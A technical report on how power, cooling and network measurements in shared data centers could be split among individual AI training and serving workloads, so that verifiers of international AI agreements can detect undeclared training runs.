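# Attributing power, cooling and network signals to individual workloads in data centers that mix AI training and serving

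## What a shared data center shows to an outside meter

A data center is a building or campus that houses racks of computers and the power supply, cooling plant and network they need. Artificial intelligence (AI) work in data centers is of two kinds. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters through a long run of repeated calculations, and inference, also called serving, runs a finished model to answer users' requests. One site may do both, sometimes alongside ordinary cloud computing and sometimes for several customers. All of this work uses the same power and network lines and the same cooling plant, so a meter on a shared line measures only the total. Attribution means working out how much of that total belongs to each workload.

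Interest in the problem comes largely from proposals for international agreements on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that rivals do the same. Inspectors would have to confirm both that declared computing was what the declaring party claimed and that no large undeclared computing took place. Without the second check, a violator could evade a cap on the size of training runs by leaving a run off its declaration. Power meters are one candidate tool, because if a site's power use implies more computing than was declared, some computing went undeclared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, give a reason to prefer meters outside the machines. On-chip logs require trust in hardware that the inspected party controls,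 whereas an inspector can clamp a meter around an input cable and secure it against tampering.

The operator runs the data center and controls its hardware, software and schedules. The verifier is an outside party that checks what the operator runs without relying on the operator's word. A declared workload is one the operator has told the verifier about, and a covert job is an undeclared training job on a monitored site. Background load is everything else behind the same meter as the job being examined.

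### Electricity, from the feed to the chip

Power enters a campus at the point of interconnection, where the site's cables meet the grid. Transformers step the voltage down. An uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with converters, keeps the site running during outages and can also smooth the load. Distribution panels split the supply among racks, and a power supply unit in each rack converts alternating current to direct current. Regulators on the circuit boards then lower the voltage to below one volt for the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Most of these accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs).

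Every stage between the feed and the chip loses some power. In *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) put the losses at 2–3% in site distribution, 2–4% in the battery system, 4–6% in the rack supply and 8–12% in the board regulators. If each figure is a share of the power entering that stage, 77–85% of the power reaches the chip, and a chip that consumes 1,000 watts adds roughly 1,180 to 1,300 watts at the feed, not counting cooling.

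*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes one such hierarchy in unusual detail. The 150-megawatt site has about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in five buildings of around 30 megawatts each. Each building has four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards rated at around 3 megawatts each. Panels below the switchboards are rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts. A rack of 36 GPUs has a budget of 49.2 kilowatts, so one panel feeds about four racks.

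| Where the meter sits | What shares the line | What the reading contains |
|---|---|---|
| Site feed, 150 MW | Every building and tenant | All computing, cooling and conversion losses |
| Main switchboard, about 3 MW | Many racks of mixed types, plus cooling equipment | Several jobs, or a slice of one large job |
| Panel, up to 197.5 kW | A handful of racks | Computing, with some network, storage or cooling racks |
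| Rack, about 49 kW | 36 GPUs and their support hardware | Usually one tenant, often one job |

The difficulty of attributing power to a job depends heavily on where the meter is. At Meta's rack budget, a job on 1,000 of those GPUs comes to about 1.4 megawatts. That is 0.9% of the site's supply and under 5% of a building's, but nearly half of one switchboard's capacity if the operator placed the whole job there. The operator could also spread it over twenty switchboards.

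Operators already have meters further inside the data center, but their precision is limited. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second and log them every few seconds, which blurs anything that repeats once a second. Ardestani and colleagues compared these readings with those from an oscilloscope on a rack input and from the sensors at the panels, and found that the power supplies also read consistently high. The team now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which best matches the panel sensors. A verifier should expect at least as much trouble reconciling instruments as Meta had with full access to its own equipment.

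### Heat and data

Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips leaves them as heat. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) lists the central equipment that removes it: chillers, cooling towers, pumps, heat exchangers and piping. The paper notes that computing equipment can account for as much as 90% of a site's load. The usual measure of the remainder is power usage effectiveness, the facility's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Mughees and colleagues calculate that when this ratio is 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and losses before power reaches the computers take 9–17% of the facility's energy.

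Tenants share the cooling plant even when they have separate electrical panels. A flow and temperature meter on a chilled-water loop measures the combined heat from every rack on the loop, and the reading from a power meter on the chillers also depends on the weather. At Meta's site, which has no central liquid cooling, planners set aside 300 kilowatts per switchboard for mechanical equipment. In summer the cooling load exceeded the planned level for short intervals. This equipment draws power from the same switchboards as the racks, so a hot afternoon raises the switchboard's power reading even when the computing doesn't change.

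Data takes a third route, through layers of switches. Servers connect to a switch in or near their rack, rack switches connect to a middle layer that Meta calls the fabric, and that layer connects to a spine that joins the whole cluster. Meta's GPUs exchange training data over a dedicated back-end network at up to 800 gigabits per second each, while a separate front-end network carries general traffic at 200 gigabits per second. A counter on a rack switch measures the traffic of the few jobs in that rack. A counter on a spine link measures mixed traffic from across the cluster and captures only part of any one transfer, because Meta's network spreads packets over many paths once they leave the rack switch. The switches also add to the background power load, with the back-end network taking 8–9% of the site's power budget.

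### Two loads with different rhythms

A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs. In each iteration, every chip draws high power while it works through its share of the data and computes corrections to the model, then less power while the chips exchange and combine those corrections. No chip can start the next iteration until the exchange is done. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this as alternating "up" and "down" phases, with computing taking 55–80% of each cycle. The rate at which the cycle repeats is the run's cadence. Kimpson and colleagues use a cadence of about one cycle a second, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings that repeat from once a second to once every tens of seconds.

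The chips' power draw rises and falls in step, so their swings add up instead of cancelling. Estimates of how far the power drops vary. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on damping these swings, describes large clusters shedding 80–95% of their load in fractions of a second. Mughees and colleagues describe falls from near full power to an idle floor of 20–25%. Kimpson and colleagues, who take their training parameters from Ko and Zhu, set the low phase on average only about 30% below the high one. Part of this variation probably reflects real differences between training runs. Ardestani and colleagues trace the swings to communication that does not overlap with computing, so a run whose software overlaps the two more fully should dip less.

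Serving has no such common rhythm. Each request starts with a short, high-power phase in which the model reads the prompt, followed by a longer phase in which it generates the answer piece by piece. Servers process many requests together, and, as Kimpson and colleagues explain, requests join and leave the batch at every step, so the power fluctuates over a broad range of frequencies with no dominant one. Total power also rises and falls with user demand over the day, and the operator can't shift these peaks and troughs much because people expect prompt answers. Ordinary cloud computing draws even steadier power. *EasyRider* describes tens or hundreds of millions of tiny jobs with staggered starts, whose combined draw changes over minutes or hours.

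Whether training or serving looks steadier depends on the timescale. In hourly readings, a big training run stays close to rated power for days or months, while serving rises and falls with the working day. In readings taken several times a second, the training run's power draw pulses, while the serving fleet's fluctuates more randomly. A verifier with only hourly energy totals would have to rely on the daily pattern, which operators can change for ordinary reasons.

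### Who shares a site

Hyperscale data centers serve one very large cloud or internet company. In colocation, a landlord leases racks or halls to many companies, which share its electricity, cooling and network connections. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives hyperscale companies 48% of world capacity at the end of 2025 and colocation leased to other companies 20%, with the rest on companies' own premises. Hyperscale companies lease about 40% of their capacity, or about 19% of the world's, so nearly two-fifths of the world's capacity is in leased space.

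*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) gives a much larger figure for colocation, more than 90% of public data centers. It also puts colocation at roughly a fifth of global computing capacity, and names no source for either number. The fifth agrees with Synergy. The 90% looks like a count of buildings, since ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) forecast 5,544 colocation sites among 6,111 public ones by the end of 2025, which is 91%. But two later ABI forecasts, *Number of Colocation Data Centers by Region, 2026-2035* (2026) and *Number of Hyperscale Data Centers by Region, 2026-2035* (2026), give 3,874 colocation and 3,207 hyperscale sites for 2026, which would make colocation about 55% of the combined total. ABI's earlier forecast had only 567 hyperscale sites, and Synergy counts 1,360, so the firms are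 evidently not counting the same thing. Capacity is a safer measure for a verifier, though it does not separate AI from other computing either.

In a colocation data center, the landlord controls the power feeds and cooling, while the tenants control what runs and when. Vercellino and colleagues note that these sites often have little visibility into the power use of individual racks or servers. A verifier could therefore get full cooperation from the landlord and still learn nothing about individual jobs.

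A single-operator site can be mixed too. Ardestani and colleagues state that Meta's cluster can run either training or inference jobs, and their power management has to handle several jobs of different sizes on the same electrical equipment. Vercellino and colleagues point to a public record from the Shanghai AI Lab of 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, covering initial training, later fine-tuning and inference. The clearest account of capacity moving between serving and training is a March 2025 text by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek serves users on all of its nodes (groups of GPUs that work as one server) during the daytime peak, then moves some to research and training at night.

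It is unclear how many data centers switch between serving and training as DeepSeek reports doing. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) says it is also common to build AI data centers for one purpose or the other, and Meta sized its data center for training and measured it mainly under training. DeepSeek's evidence is one company's report about itself, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that every site has a fixed type that a verifier could establish once. When a site runs training overnight as demand for serving falls, its total power draw flattens, and a training pattern at 3 a.m. matches what the operator would have declared.

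### Presence, ownership and size

Suppose a verifier has a meter on the power feed of a 30-megawatt building. The operator has declared a chat service and one small training job belonging to tenant A. The reading swings by 2 megawatts about once a second.

Detection means establishing whether any training is present, and it probably is. Kimpson and colleagues stress that a meter picks up a periodic schedule and not training as such, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set off the same alarm. Attribution means identifying whose job causes the swing in power. It could be tenant A's job, grown well past its declared size, or a job run by tenant B, who declared nothing, and the total on the feed may look the same in both cases. Quantification means estimating how many arithmetic operations the job performs. If the job sheds 80% of its power in each dip, a 2-megawatt swing implies a job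 of 2.5 megawatts. If it sheds 30%, the job draws 6.7 megawatts. Converting megawatts to operations also requires a guess about how efficiently the chips are working. A verifier can therefore be confident that training is under way without knowing whether it breaks a limit.

Two numbers describe how well a detection test works. The detection rate is the share of cases with training in which the test raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without training in which it does. Neither means much alone, since a test that always raises an alarm has a perfect detection rate. Most tests compare a score with a threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both rates. Kimpson and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 1% for each five-minute recording and report a detection rate of at least 96% in simulations where the operator does not hide the training.

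A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. A verifier with a hundred such sites would have nearly 300 a day to investigate. A test meant for continuous monitoring therefore has to pool its evidence over longer periods. For the same reason, Kimpson and colleagues also give results for a full day of observation, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole run.

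What counts as a false alarm also depends on what the rules permit. The compliant site in their simulations runs four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, and the threshold allows for them. An alarm there means that one dominant training run has replaced the declared serving load. Under an agreement that banned all training, those eight background jobs would be violations, but the test would not flag them.

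## Splitting one measured total among several workloads

Disaggregation means estimating the parts of one measured total without metering each part separately. If two tenants share a feed that reads 20 megawatts, a disaggregation method might estimate that tenant A draws 12 megawatts and tenant B draws 8. Classification is an easier task. A classifier takes a recording of one workload running alone and labels it, for example as "training" or with the name of a program. Given a feed that carries five jobs at once, it would still return one label, without estimating how much power each job draws.

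Much published work on recognizing computing jobs from their power draw treats the task as classification. Granados, Probst and colleagues point out in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* that earlier power signatures for supercomputer programs describe a whole recording and cannot be used to identify new combinations of known programs. This is a limitation on a shared feed, where new combinations are normal.

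### One reading, several unknowns

At any instant t, the reading on a shared feed is

P(t) = overhead(t) + P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + P_K(t)

Here K is the number of workloads, and overhead is power not used for computing: cooling, conversion losses, fans and the idle draw of machines. The equation holds because power on separate circuits adds up. Copos and Peisert (2020) rely on this in *Catch Me If You Can* for jobs on separate machines. Jobs on the same machine can interfere with each other, and Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues warn in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* that the jobs' combined draw may differ from the sum of what each would draw alone.

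Planners use the equation to calculate a total from its parts. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), for example, starts from simulated power for each inference server, adds up the servers in each hall, includes a constant for hardware other than GPUs, and multiplies by a fixed ratio for cooling and losses. Each set of parts gives exactly one total. A verifier has to work back from the total to the parts, which is harder because more than one set of parts can give the same total.

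The meter gives only one total at each instant. Even if the verifier knows the overhead, the power draw of each of the K workloads remains unknown. If a split fits the reading, moving one megawatt from the first workload to the second produces another split that fits equally well. A longer recording does not help by itself, because each new reading adds K new unknowns. With five workloads, five minutes of readings at one per second give 300 equations in 1,500 unknowns.

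Some splits are physically impossible because no workload can draw less than zero power or more than its hardware can take. If two tenants each have equipment for at most 15 megawatts and together draw 20, each must be drawing between 5 and 15. Such ranges are usually too wide to show whether a tenant broke a limit.

Suppose two identical halls share a power feed and run the same kind of training in step. Their draws have the same shape over time, and their combined draw peaks at 10 megawatts. The total would be the same at every instant whether hall A drew 60% and hall B 40%, or each drew half. If an agreement capped each hall at 5.5 megawatts, the 60/40 split would violate it and the even split would not. Neither a faster meter on the shared feed nor a better algorithm could distinguish the two cases from the total alone.

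*Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring* (Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2013) treats the general problem by deriving upper bounds on the probability that any algorithm can tell scenarios apart from one total. For real data, it calculates how the bounds depend on measurement noise, sampling rate and device use. The two halls are the extreme case, where the verifier has only a 50% chance of picking the right version if both are equally likely beforehand.

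### What can make the split unique

Known power patterns can remove most of the unknowns. Suppose the verifier has a reference recording of each workload, made while it runs declared work, to compare with later signals. If the shape of each workload's power draw stays the same, the verifier only has to find its size. That reduces the 1,500 unknowns to five, one per workload, and 300 readings are plenty if the shapes differ enough.

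An abrupt start or stop shows a job's power draw more directly. If a job ends and the total falls by 3 megawatts within a second, that job was drawing about 3 megawatts, whatever else was running. The inference fails if another job starts or stops at the same moment.

A schedule lets the verifier match those steps to specific jobs. It also shows when a job ran alone, which is a good time to make a reference recording. But the operator writes the schedule, and a covert job will not be on it.

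In the two-hall case, adding a meter on hall A resolves the ambiguity. It reads either 6 megawatts or 5, and subtraction gives hall B's power. If the overhead is known and the K workloads are on separate circuits, K − 1 meters in addition to the one on the total are enough to determine each workload's power.

### When two patterns look alike

How different do the patterns have to be? The case of two workloads has an exact answer. Start with a reference pattern for each, subtract its average, and scale it so that its standard deviation is 1 megawatt. Call the results s₁(t) and s₂(t). The measured total, also with its average removed, is then

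a₁s₁(t) + a₂s₂(t) + error

where a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of the two workloads' swings. The least-squares method chooses the a₁ and a₂ that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Let n be the number of readings, σ² the variance of the error in each, and r the correlation between the two patterns, which is 1 when they rise and fall identically and 0 when they have no linear relation. If the errors are independent of each other, the variance of each estimated size is

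σ² / [n(1 − r²)]

The factor 1 − r² is the fraction of one pattern's variance that the other pattern cannot reproduce, and only that fraction helps to tell them apart. At a correlation of 0.95 it is 0.0975, so the variance of each workload's estimated contribution is 1/0.0975, or about 10.3, times what it would be for uncorrelated patterns.

| Correlation between patterns | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
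|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

With 100 readings and an error of 0.5 megawatts in each, uncorrelated patterns give a standard error of 0.05 megawatts per workload. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error rises to 0.16 megawatts, and the verifier would need more than 1,000 readings to bring it back to 0.05. The combined size of the two swings is still known to within about 0.05 megawatts, but the difference between them has a standard error of 0.32 megawatts. The verifier can therefore have a good estimate of how much of this kind of work is running without knowing reliably whose it is. The formula divides by zero when the correlation is exactly 1, as it is for the two halls.

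The same problem appears in household load monitoring, where *Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming for State-based Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2021) cites an earlier finding that loads with similar consumption patterns are hard to separate. *A Fundamental Bound on Performance of Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2019) proves that no unbiased algorithm, meaning one whose estimates are right on average, can reduce its error below a certain bound. The "noise" in that proof includes the consumption of small loads that the algorithm is not trying to identify. In a data center, that noise could include megawatts drawn by other tenants' workloads.

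The formula also assumes that the reference patterns are exactly right, but modelled patterns can be far off. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the power of training, online inference and offline inference from workload records, using a separate curve for each class to convert reported chip utilization into watts. Its basic training curve can exceed measured mean training power by 15–45%. If a verifier used such a curve for a declared job that really draws 10 megawatts, the expected draw would be 11.5 to 14.5 megawatts. The residual, which is the measured total minus the expected draw of the declared workloads, would then be 1.5 to 4.5 megawatts too low, enough to hide a covert job of that size. More readings would not correct this, because the curve is wrong by the same amount every time.

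### From household appliances to identical chips

The idea of reading many loads from one meter comes from household electricity monitoring. *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (Hart, 1992) describes a device that analyses current and voltage where power enters a building and works out the energy use of individual appliances as they turn on and off. The Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body, had paid for the work since the early 1980s because utilities wanted to study customers' electricity use without wiring a sensor to every appliance.

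The method detects steps in the measured total. In one of Hart's examples, a refrigerator draws 250 watts of ordinary power and 200 volt-amperes of reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. A rise of that size means the refrigerator has switched on, and an equal fall means it has switched off. In a two-hour recording from a family home, a refrigerator cycles three times and a heater six times, and their steps are easy to tell apart by size. Because the monitor also measures reactive power, it may be able to distinguish appliances that have the same wattage.

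The method assumes that only a few appliances change state in a short interval, which Hart called the switch continuity principle. The method works for appliances that are either on or off. Later research extended it to machines with several distinct settings, such as washing machines. Light dimmers and variable-speed tools remained difficult because their power changes without clear steps.

Hart also framed the task as a search for the combination of appliance states whose total comes closest to the reading. *NILMTK* (2014), which describes an open-source research toolkit, notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of appliances. Twenty on/off appliances have about a million combinations. The search also treats each instant separately, which *Towards trustworthy Energy Disaggregation* (2022), a review of the field, calls a major shortcoming because it ignores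 how a load changes over time. Researchers then turned to hidden Markov models, which describe each appliance as moving between a few states with certain probabilities, and later to neural networks.

Splitting a measured total is harder for a cluster of identical accelerators than for a house, because most of the differences that distinguish household appliances are missing. A refrigerator and a heater change the total by different amounts, while identical GPUs produce similar steps. If five of ten identical servers are running, 252 different sets of five would give the same total. A verifier may only need to know how much each job uses, not which servers are running, but jobs do not have standard sizes as appliances do. At the rack budget Meta uses, a step of 1.4 megawatts means that about 1,000 GPUs have started work, and the step would look the same whichever tenant started them. Reactive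 power would probably add little information where all the racks use the same power supplies. A large training run also changes the state of thousands of chips together about once a second, and a serving fleet's power varies continuously, more like Hart's light dimmer than his refrigerator, which switches on and off.

Guan, Bashir and colleagues (2023) argue in *WattScope* that a server's total power should be easier to split among its workloads than a house's is among its appliances. Most household loads are heating elements, motors or both, so their signatures resemble each other, and thermostats switch them at irregular times. Many cloud jobs repeat on a fixed timetable and use a server in distinctive ways. The argument is good for a server running many unrelated programs, but much weaker for a hall where every chip is either training or serving, because there may be only two broad kinds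 of pattern to tell apart, with several tenants producing each.

### WattScope

WattScope adapts methods for splitting a household's metered power among its appliances to data centers. Guan and colleagues built it for energy and carbon accounting. A cloud customer may want to know how much power each of its applications uses but lack the privileged access that software meters require. The facility, however, already has meters on servers or racks.

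WattScope has a library of neural networks. Each network takes the last 100 readings of a server's total power and estimates how much of the current total belongs to one job. Training the networks requires examples in which each job's true power is known. During operation, the data center's scheduler supplies the number and names of the jobs on a server and a rough description of how variable, regular and power-hungry they are. WattScope then picks the network trained on the most similar mix. A monitor checks whether the estimated shares add up to the measured total and requests a different network if the gap stays too large.

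That check would catch a change in the workload mix if the estimates no longer added up to the measured total. It would miss a wrong split that added up correctly, because different splits can have the same sum. WattScope also assumes that the scheduler's list of jobs is complete. If a server ran six jobs but the list included only five, WattScope would tend to spread the sixth job's power among those five.

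The data came from published records of processor and memory use, taken every five minutes, for about 2.7 million virtual machines at Microsoft and 2.5 million jobs at Google. Guan and colleagues knew of no public dataset with the actual power of individual applications, so they calculated it. They replayed a sample of the records on one physical server, measured its power, and used the relationship between use and power to estimate power for the rest. The error figures for the calculated data therefore include mistakes in splitting the total but not mistakes in converting use to power.

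In a test with five jobs on one server, WattScope's neural network had an average error of 22% of a job's mean power. Always guessing each job's mean gave an error of 33%, so the network removed less than a third of the error of a very crude method. Hart's combination search had an error of 105%, far worse than guessing the mean. In a second test, which used 1,100 servers from Google's records with about 40 jobs on each, WattScope's average error was about 9%. The error was 10% or less for 69% of the jobs and 90% for the worst job.

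Guan and colleagues explain that forty jobs are easier to disaggregate than five because the ups and downs of many independent background jobs partly cancel, which leaves a smoother background. If the standard deviation of a job's power is less than 10% of its mean, guessing the mean would already give an error below 10%, so disaggregation may have contributed little to some of the good results. The researchers also replayed the jobs from 30 of Google's servers on a real cluster for three weeks and got an average error of 7%, measured against the power each job used when run alone.

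WattScope performs badly on variable jobs with no regular pattern, especially when several of them draw a lot of power. Variability affected the error most, followed by regularity and then power draw. The overall results look good because only 12% of the sampled Microsoft jobs had a standard deviation larger than their mean. The sampled jobs were ordinary cloud computing on CPUs, and five-minute averages would completely hide a training run's cadence. A large training run might look like an easy case at that resolution, since its average power is steady. But the system would need information that the run was present, and its designers would need a recording of the run to train the system on.

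### Identifying supercomputer jobs from their power

Research on supercomputers has produced higher scores, mostly because it avoids having to split a total among workloads. Copos and Peisert come closest to a verifier's situation. They wanted to catch misuse of research computers, such as a 2014 case of cryptocurrency mining on a US National Science Foundation machine. They put one sensor on the electrical supply of a 36-machine rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second while standard scientific test programs ran one at a time. They then trained a classifier to recognize each program's pattern from groups of four two-second windows.

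The abstract reports precision up to 97% and recall of 95%. Precision is the share of identifications of a program that were right, and recall is the share of that program's samples that the classifier recognized. Results varied widely by program. Three of the ten programs in the final test scored 100% on both measures. Another, CG, had a recall of 3% because the classifier confused it with other programs. IS had a recall of 100% but a precision of 17%, because samples of most other programs were also labeled IS. EP, which draws nearly constant current, was also hard to identify. A verifier could not rely on the average, because detection would depend on which kind of program the covert job resembled.

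Copos and Peisert also tested mixtures made by adding together recordings of single programs. Accuracy fell as they added more programs, mainly because of false identifications. One resource-hungry program still had precision and recall of about 93% when mixed with ten others, but other programs became much harder to recognize. Filtering out the background had limited success, and the paper leaves disaggregation to future research. The method identifies a program within a mixture but does not estimate how much power that program uses.

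Köhler and colleagues repeated the approach on a single IBM server, with power meters at the wall socket taking 200 readings a second. They reached an F1 score of 98% for six programs in fixed configurations. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. It fell to about 85% when the number of parallel processes varied between runs, because changing this setting changed the program's power readings, even though nobody was trying to disguise the workload. They ran one workload at a time, with as little else active as possible, and left simultaneous workloads to later work.

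*Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) is mainly notable for its scale. It uses a year of data from 2021 on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Every machine in Summit reports its power once a second, and the scheduler records which machines each job used, so adding up the power of those machines isolates each job before any analysis begins. An automatic grouping method sorted about 60,000 jobs into 119 classes by the shape of their power use, and a classifier can match a new job to a class or mark it as unknown.

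The 60,000 jobs came from a set of about 200,000. The rest fell outside the classes the researchers kept, partly because they set aside groups that were too small or too mixed. Even on this ordinary machine with cooperative users, most jobs did not fit a clean, common pattern, so a verifier who treated every unfamiliar pattern as suspicious would have many jobs to investigate. Karimi and colleagues have a person review new groups every few months before adding them to the list of classes.

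None of these studies includes users who try to hide their jobs. Copos and Peisert were motivated by misuse but exclude deliberate evasion. Köhler and colleagues want to help a scheduler place jobs efficiently, and Karimi and colleagues work for the laboratory that runs the machine. An accuracy of 98% under these conditions is evidence that programs leave recognizable traces, but little evidence of how often a covert job would be caught.

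*Minos* (2026) uses individual profiles of 18 GPU programs, including machine-learning ones, to group programs that behave similarly and predict their power with a mean error of 4%. A verifier could use such groups as known patterns, but would still have to find those patterns in a shared total.

### Training and serving behind one meter

For AI data centers, the most useful split would be between training and serving. In hourly readings, training stays nearly flat, while serving follows a daily cycle and, according to Mughees and colleagues, a weekly one. Suppose a site's power ranges from 18 megawatts at night to 26 in the afternoon. The 8-megawatt swing probably comes from serving. The constant 18 megawatts could be training, the serving fleet's night-time minimum, overhead, or a mixture, because constant loads have no pattern to distinguish them.

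Even the daily swing can be misleading when workloads share chips. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a site where inference has priority on a shared pool of GPUs and training runs on whatever is left. Training load then rises when serving falls, as it would at a site like DeepSeek's that turns to training at night, and the correlation between the two is close to −1. The least-squares variance formula contains r², so a correlation of −0.95 inflates the variance of the estimates as much as one of +0.95. The verifier can estimate the difference between the two swings well but their combined size badly, because two large swings in opposite directions can produce nearly the same total as two small ones. As the paper's title indicates, the mixture still has short ramps, so a faster meter might recover some of the information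 lost in hourly totals.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have split a real data center's total power into training and serving. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* bases its estimates for each class on workload records, so it relies on the operator's information about what ran. *Workload composition* builds its total from separate records of training jobs and user requests. The request records did not include power, so the study added energy figures from other measurements.

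Kimpson and colleagues come closest to working from the meter alone. They test whether a dominant training run has replaced the declared serving load. The small training jobs in the background have cadences from the same range as the main run's, so the background also contains weak periodic signals where the test looks for training. The test only chooses between two descriptions of the whole site, which is a much smaller task than estimating each workload's power. The model also doesn't represent tenants, so the result would be the same whether the eight background jobs belonged to one customer or eight.

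## What shared power and cooling equipment does to the signal

The previous section mostly assumed that the verifier knows the overhead. In practice, the overhead causes two unrelated problems. First, if tenants are to pay for it, someone has to decide how to divide it among them. Second, some of the shared equipment changes the shape of a workload's signal before any outside meter records it. More has been written about dividing the overhead, but the distortion is a much more serious problem for a verifier.

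### Who should pay for the overhead

Suppose two tenants draw 60 and 40 megawatts for computing, and the overhead is 4 + 0.0006P² megawatts, where P is the total computing load in megawatts. The constant 4 covers equipment that runs regardless of load. The squared term grows faster than the load, as resistive losses in cables do. At a load of 100 megawatts, the overhead is 10 megawatts and the total measured at the feed is 110 megawatts.

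Proportional division splits the 10 megawatts in the ratio of the loads, so the larger tenant gets 6.0 and the smaller 4.0. *An Allocation Model for Attributing Emissions in Multi-tenant Cloud Data Centers* (2023) divides cooling this way, multiplying the cooling equipment's energy by each tenant's share of the server and network energy. Tracing cooling directly would require measuring the temperature of every device a tenant uses.

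Marginal division assigns each tenant the overhead that would disappear if that tenant left. Overhead would fall to 4.96 megawatts without the larger tenant and to 6.16 without the smaller, so their shares are 5.04 and 3.84 megawatts. These add up to 8.88 megawatts and leave 1.12 unassigned. The method assigns the fixed 4 megawatts to neither tenant, because they would remain if either one left. It also counts 2.88 megawatts of the squared term (2 × 0.0006 × 60 × 40) twice, because that overhead exists only when both tenants are present. The unassigned 1.12 megawatts is the difference between these two amounts.

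Shapley division, a method from game theory, assigns each tenant the average of what it would add to the site's power draw across every order in which the tenants could arrive one at a time. *Aggregation-Based Datacenter Energy Management in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2017) gives the general formula. With two tenants, there are only two orders. The larger tenant adds 6.16 megawatts if it arrives first, at an empty site with no overhead, and 5.04 if it arrives second, so its share is 5.6 megawatts. The smaller tenant adds 4.96 if it arrives first and 3.84 if it arrives second, so its share is 4.4.

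| Rule | 60 MW tenant | 40 MW tenant | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6.0 MW | 4.0 MW | 0 |
| Marginal | 5.04 MW | 3.84 MW | 1.12 MW |
| Shapley | 5.6 MW | 4.4 MW | 0 |

The Shapley rule is attractive because it always divides the whole total, gives identical tenants equal shares and assigns nothing to a tenant that adds nothing. The general calculation covers every possible group of tenants, about a trillion for 40 tenants. *FaasMeter* (2024), which divides a server's energy among small cloud programs, calls exact values infeasible and approximates them, splitting idle power evenly among the active programs.

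With the overhead curve used here, the Shapley rule also splits the fixed 4 megawatts evenly and divides the rest in proportion to load. Suppose the 60-megawatt tenant reorganizes as two companies of 30 megawatts each, with every chip doing the same work as before. The site now has three tenants, so the two companies' combined share of the overhead is 6.27 megawatts, even though the single tenant's share was 5.6.

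A bill is therefore poor evidence of what ran. All three rules take as given the loads of 60 and 40 megawatts, which the verifier is trying to find out, and then divide the cost of the remainder according to some idea of fairness. More detailed accounting has the same problem. Google's method, in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), assigns machine energy to users based on their real-time use of machines, their ownership of dedicated ones and their allocations on shared ones, and then reassigns the energy of shared services. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) surveys other methods, including one that divides energy among a program's threads using Intel's built-in power readings. These accounts may be good, but the operator keeps the records and controls the hardware that produces them.

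The verifier does need to know the size of the overhead. With the curve above, a reading of 110 megawatts implies 100 megawatts of computing. If the fixed part of the overhead were really 5 megawatts, the same reading would imply 99.1 megawatts. The difference of 0.9 megawatts would power about 650 GPUs at Meta's rack budget, and the verifier could not detect the mistake with any rule for dividing the overhead.

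### Why cooling loses a one-second cycle

Chips turn electricity into heat at once, but that heat must warm metal and water before an instrument in the cooling plant registers it. In the building described earlier, power swings by 2 megawatts about once a second. Half a second at the higher level adds 1 megajoule of heat, enough to warm ten tonnes of water by about 0.02 °C before the power drops again.

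The simplest model of this is a gradual response with a time constant τ, the time the plant takes to get about two-thirds of the way to a new steady level. A cycle that repeats f times a second comes through reduced to

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

of its original size. With τ at 60 seconds and one cycle a second, this is 1/377, so the 2-megawatt swing becomes about 5 kilowatts. A daily cycle comes through almost whole. A pure delay would only shift the swing in time and would leave its size alone. It is the slow warming that averages the swing away, and a faster thermometer can't bring it back.

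A heat balance can still check the total. The heat that water carries off equals its mass flow rate times the heat needed to warm each kilogram by 1 °C (4.19 kilojoules) times the rise in temperature. At 700 kilograms a second and a rise of 10 °C, that comes to 29.3 megawatts, and an error of 0.1 °C in the temperature rise shifts the result by 0.3 megawatts. If the electric meters on the same racks average 26 megawatts over several hours, either an instrument is wrong or power is reaching the racks through an unmetered cable. But a megawatt of training and a megawatt of serving warm a shared loop equally, so the balance can test whether the metering is complete but does little to show which workload used the power.

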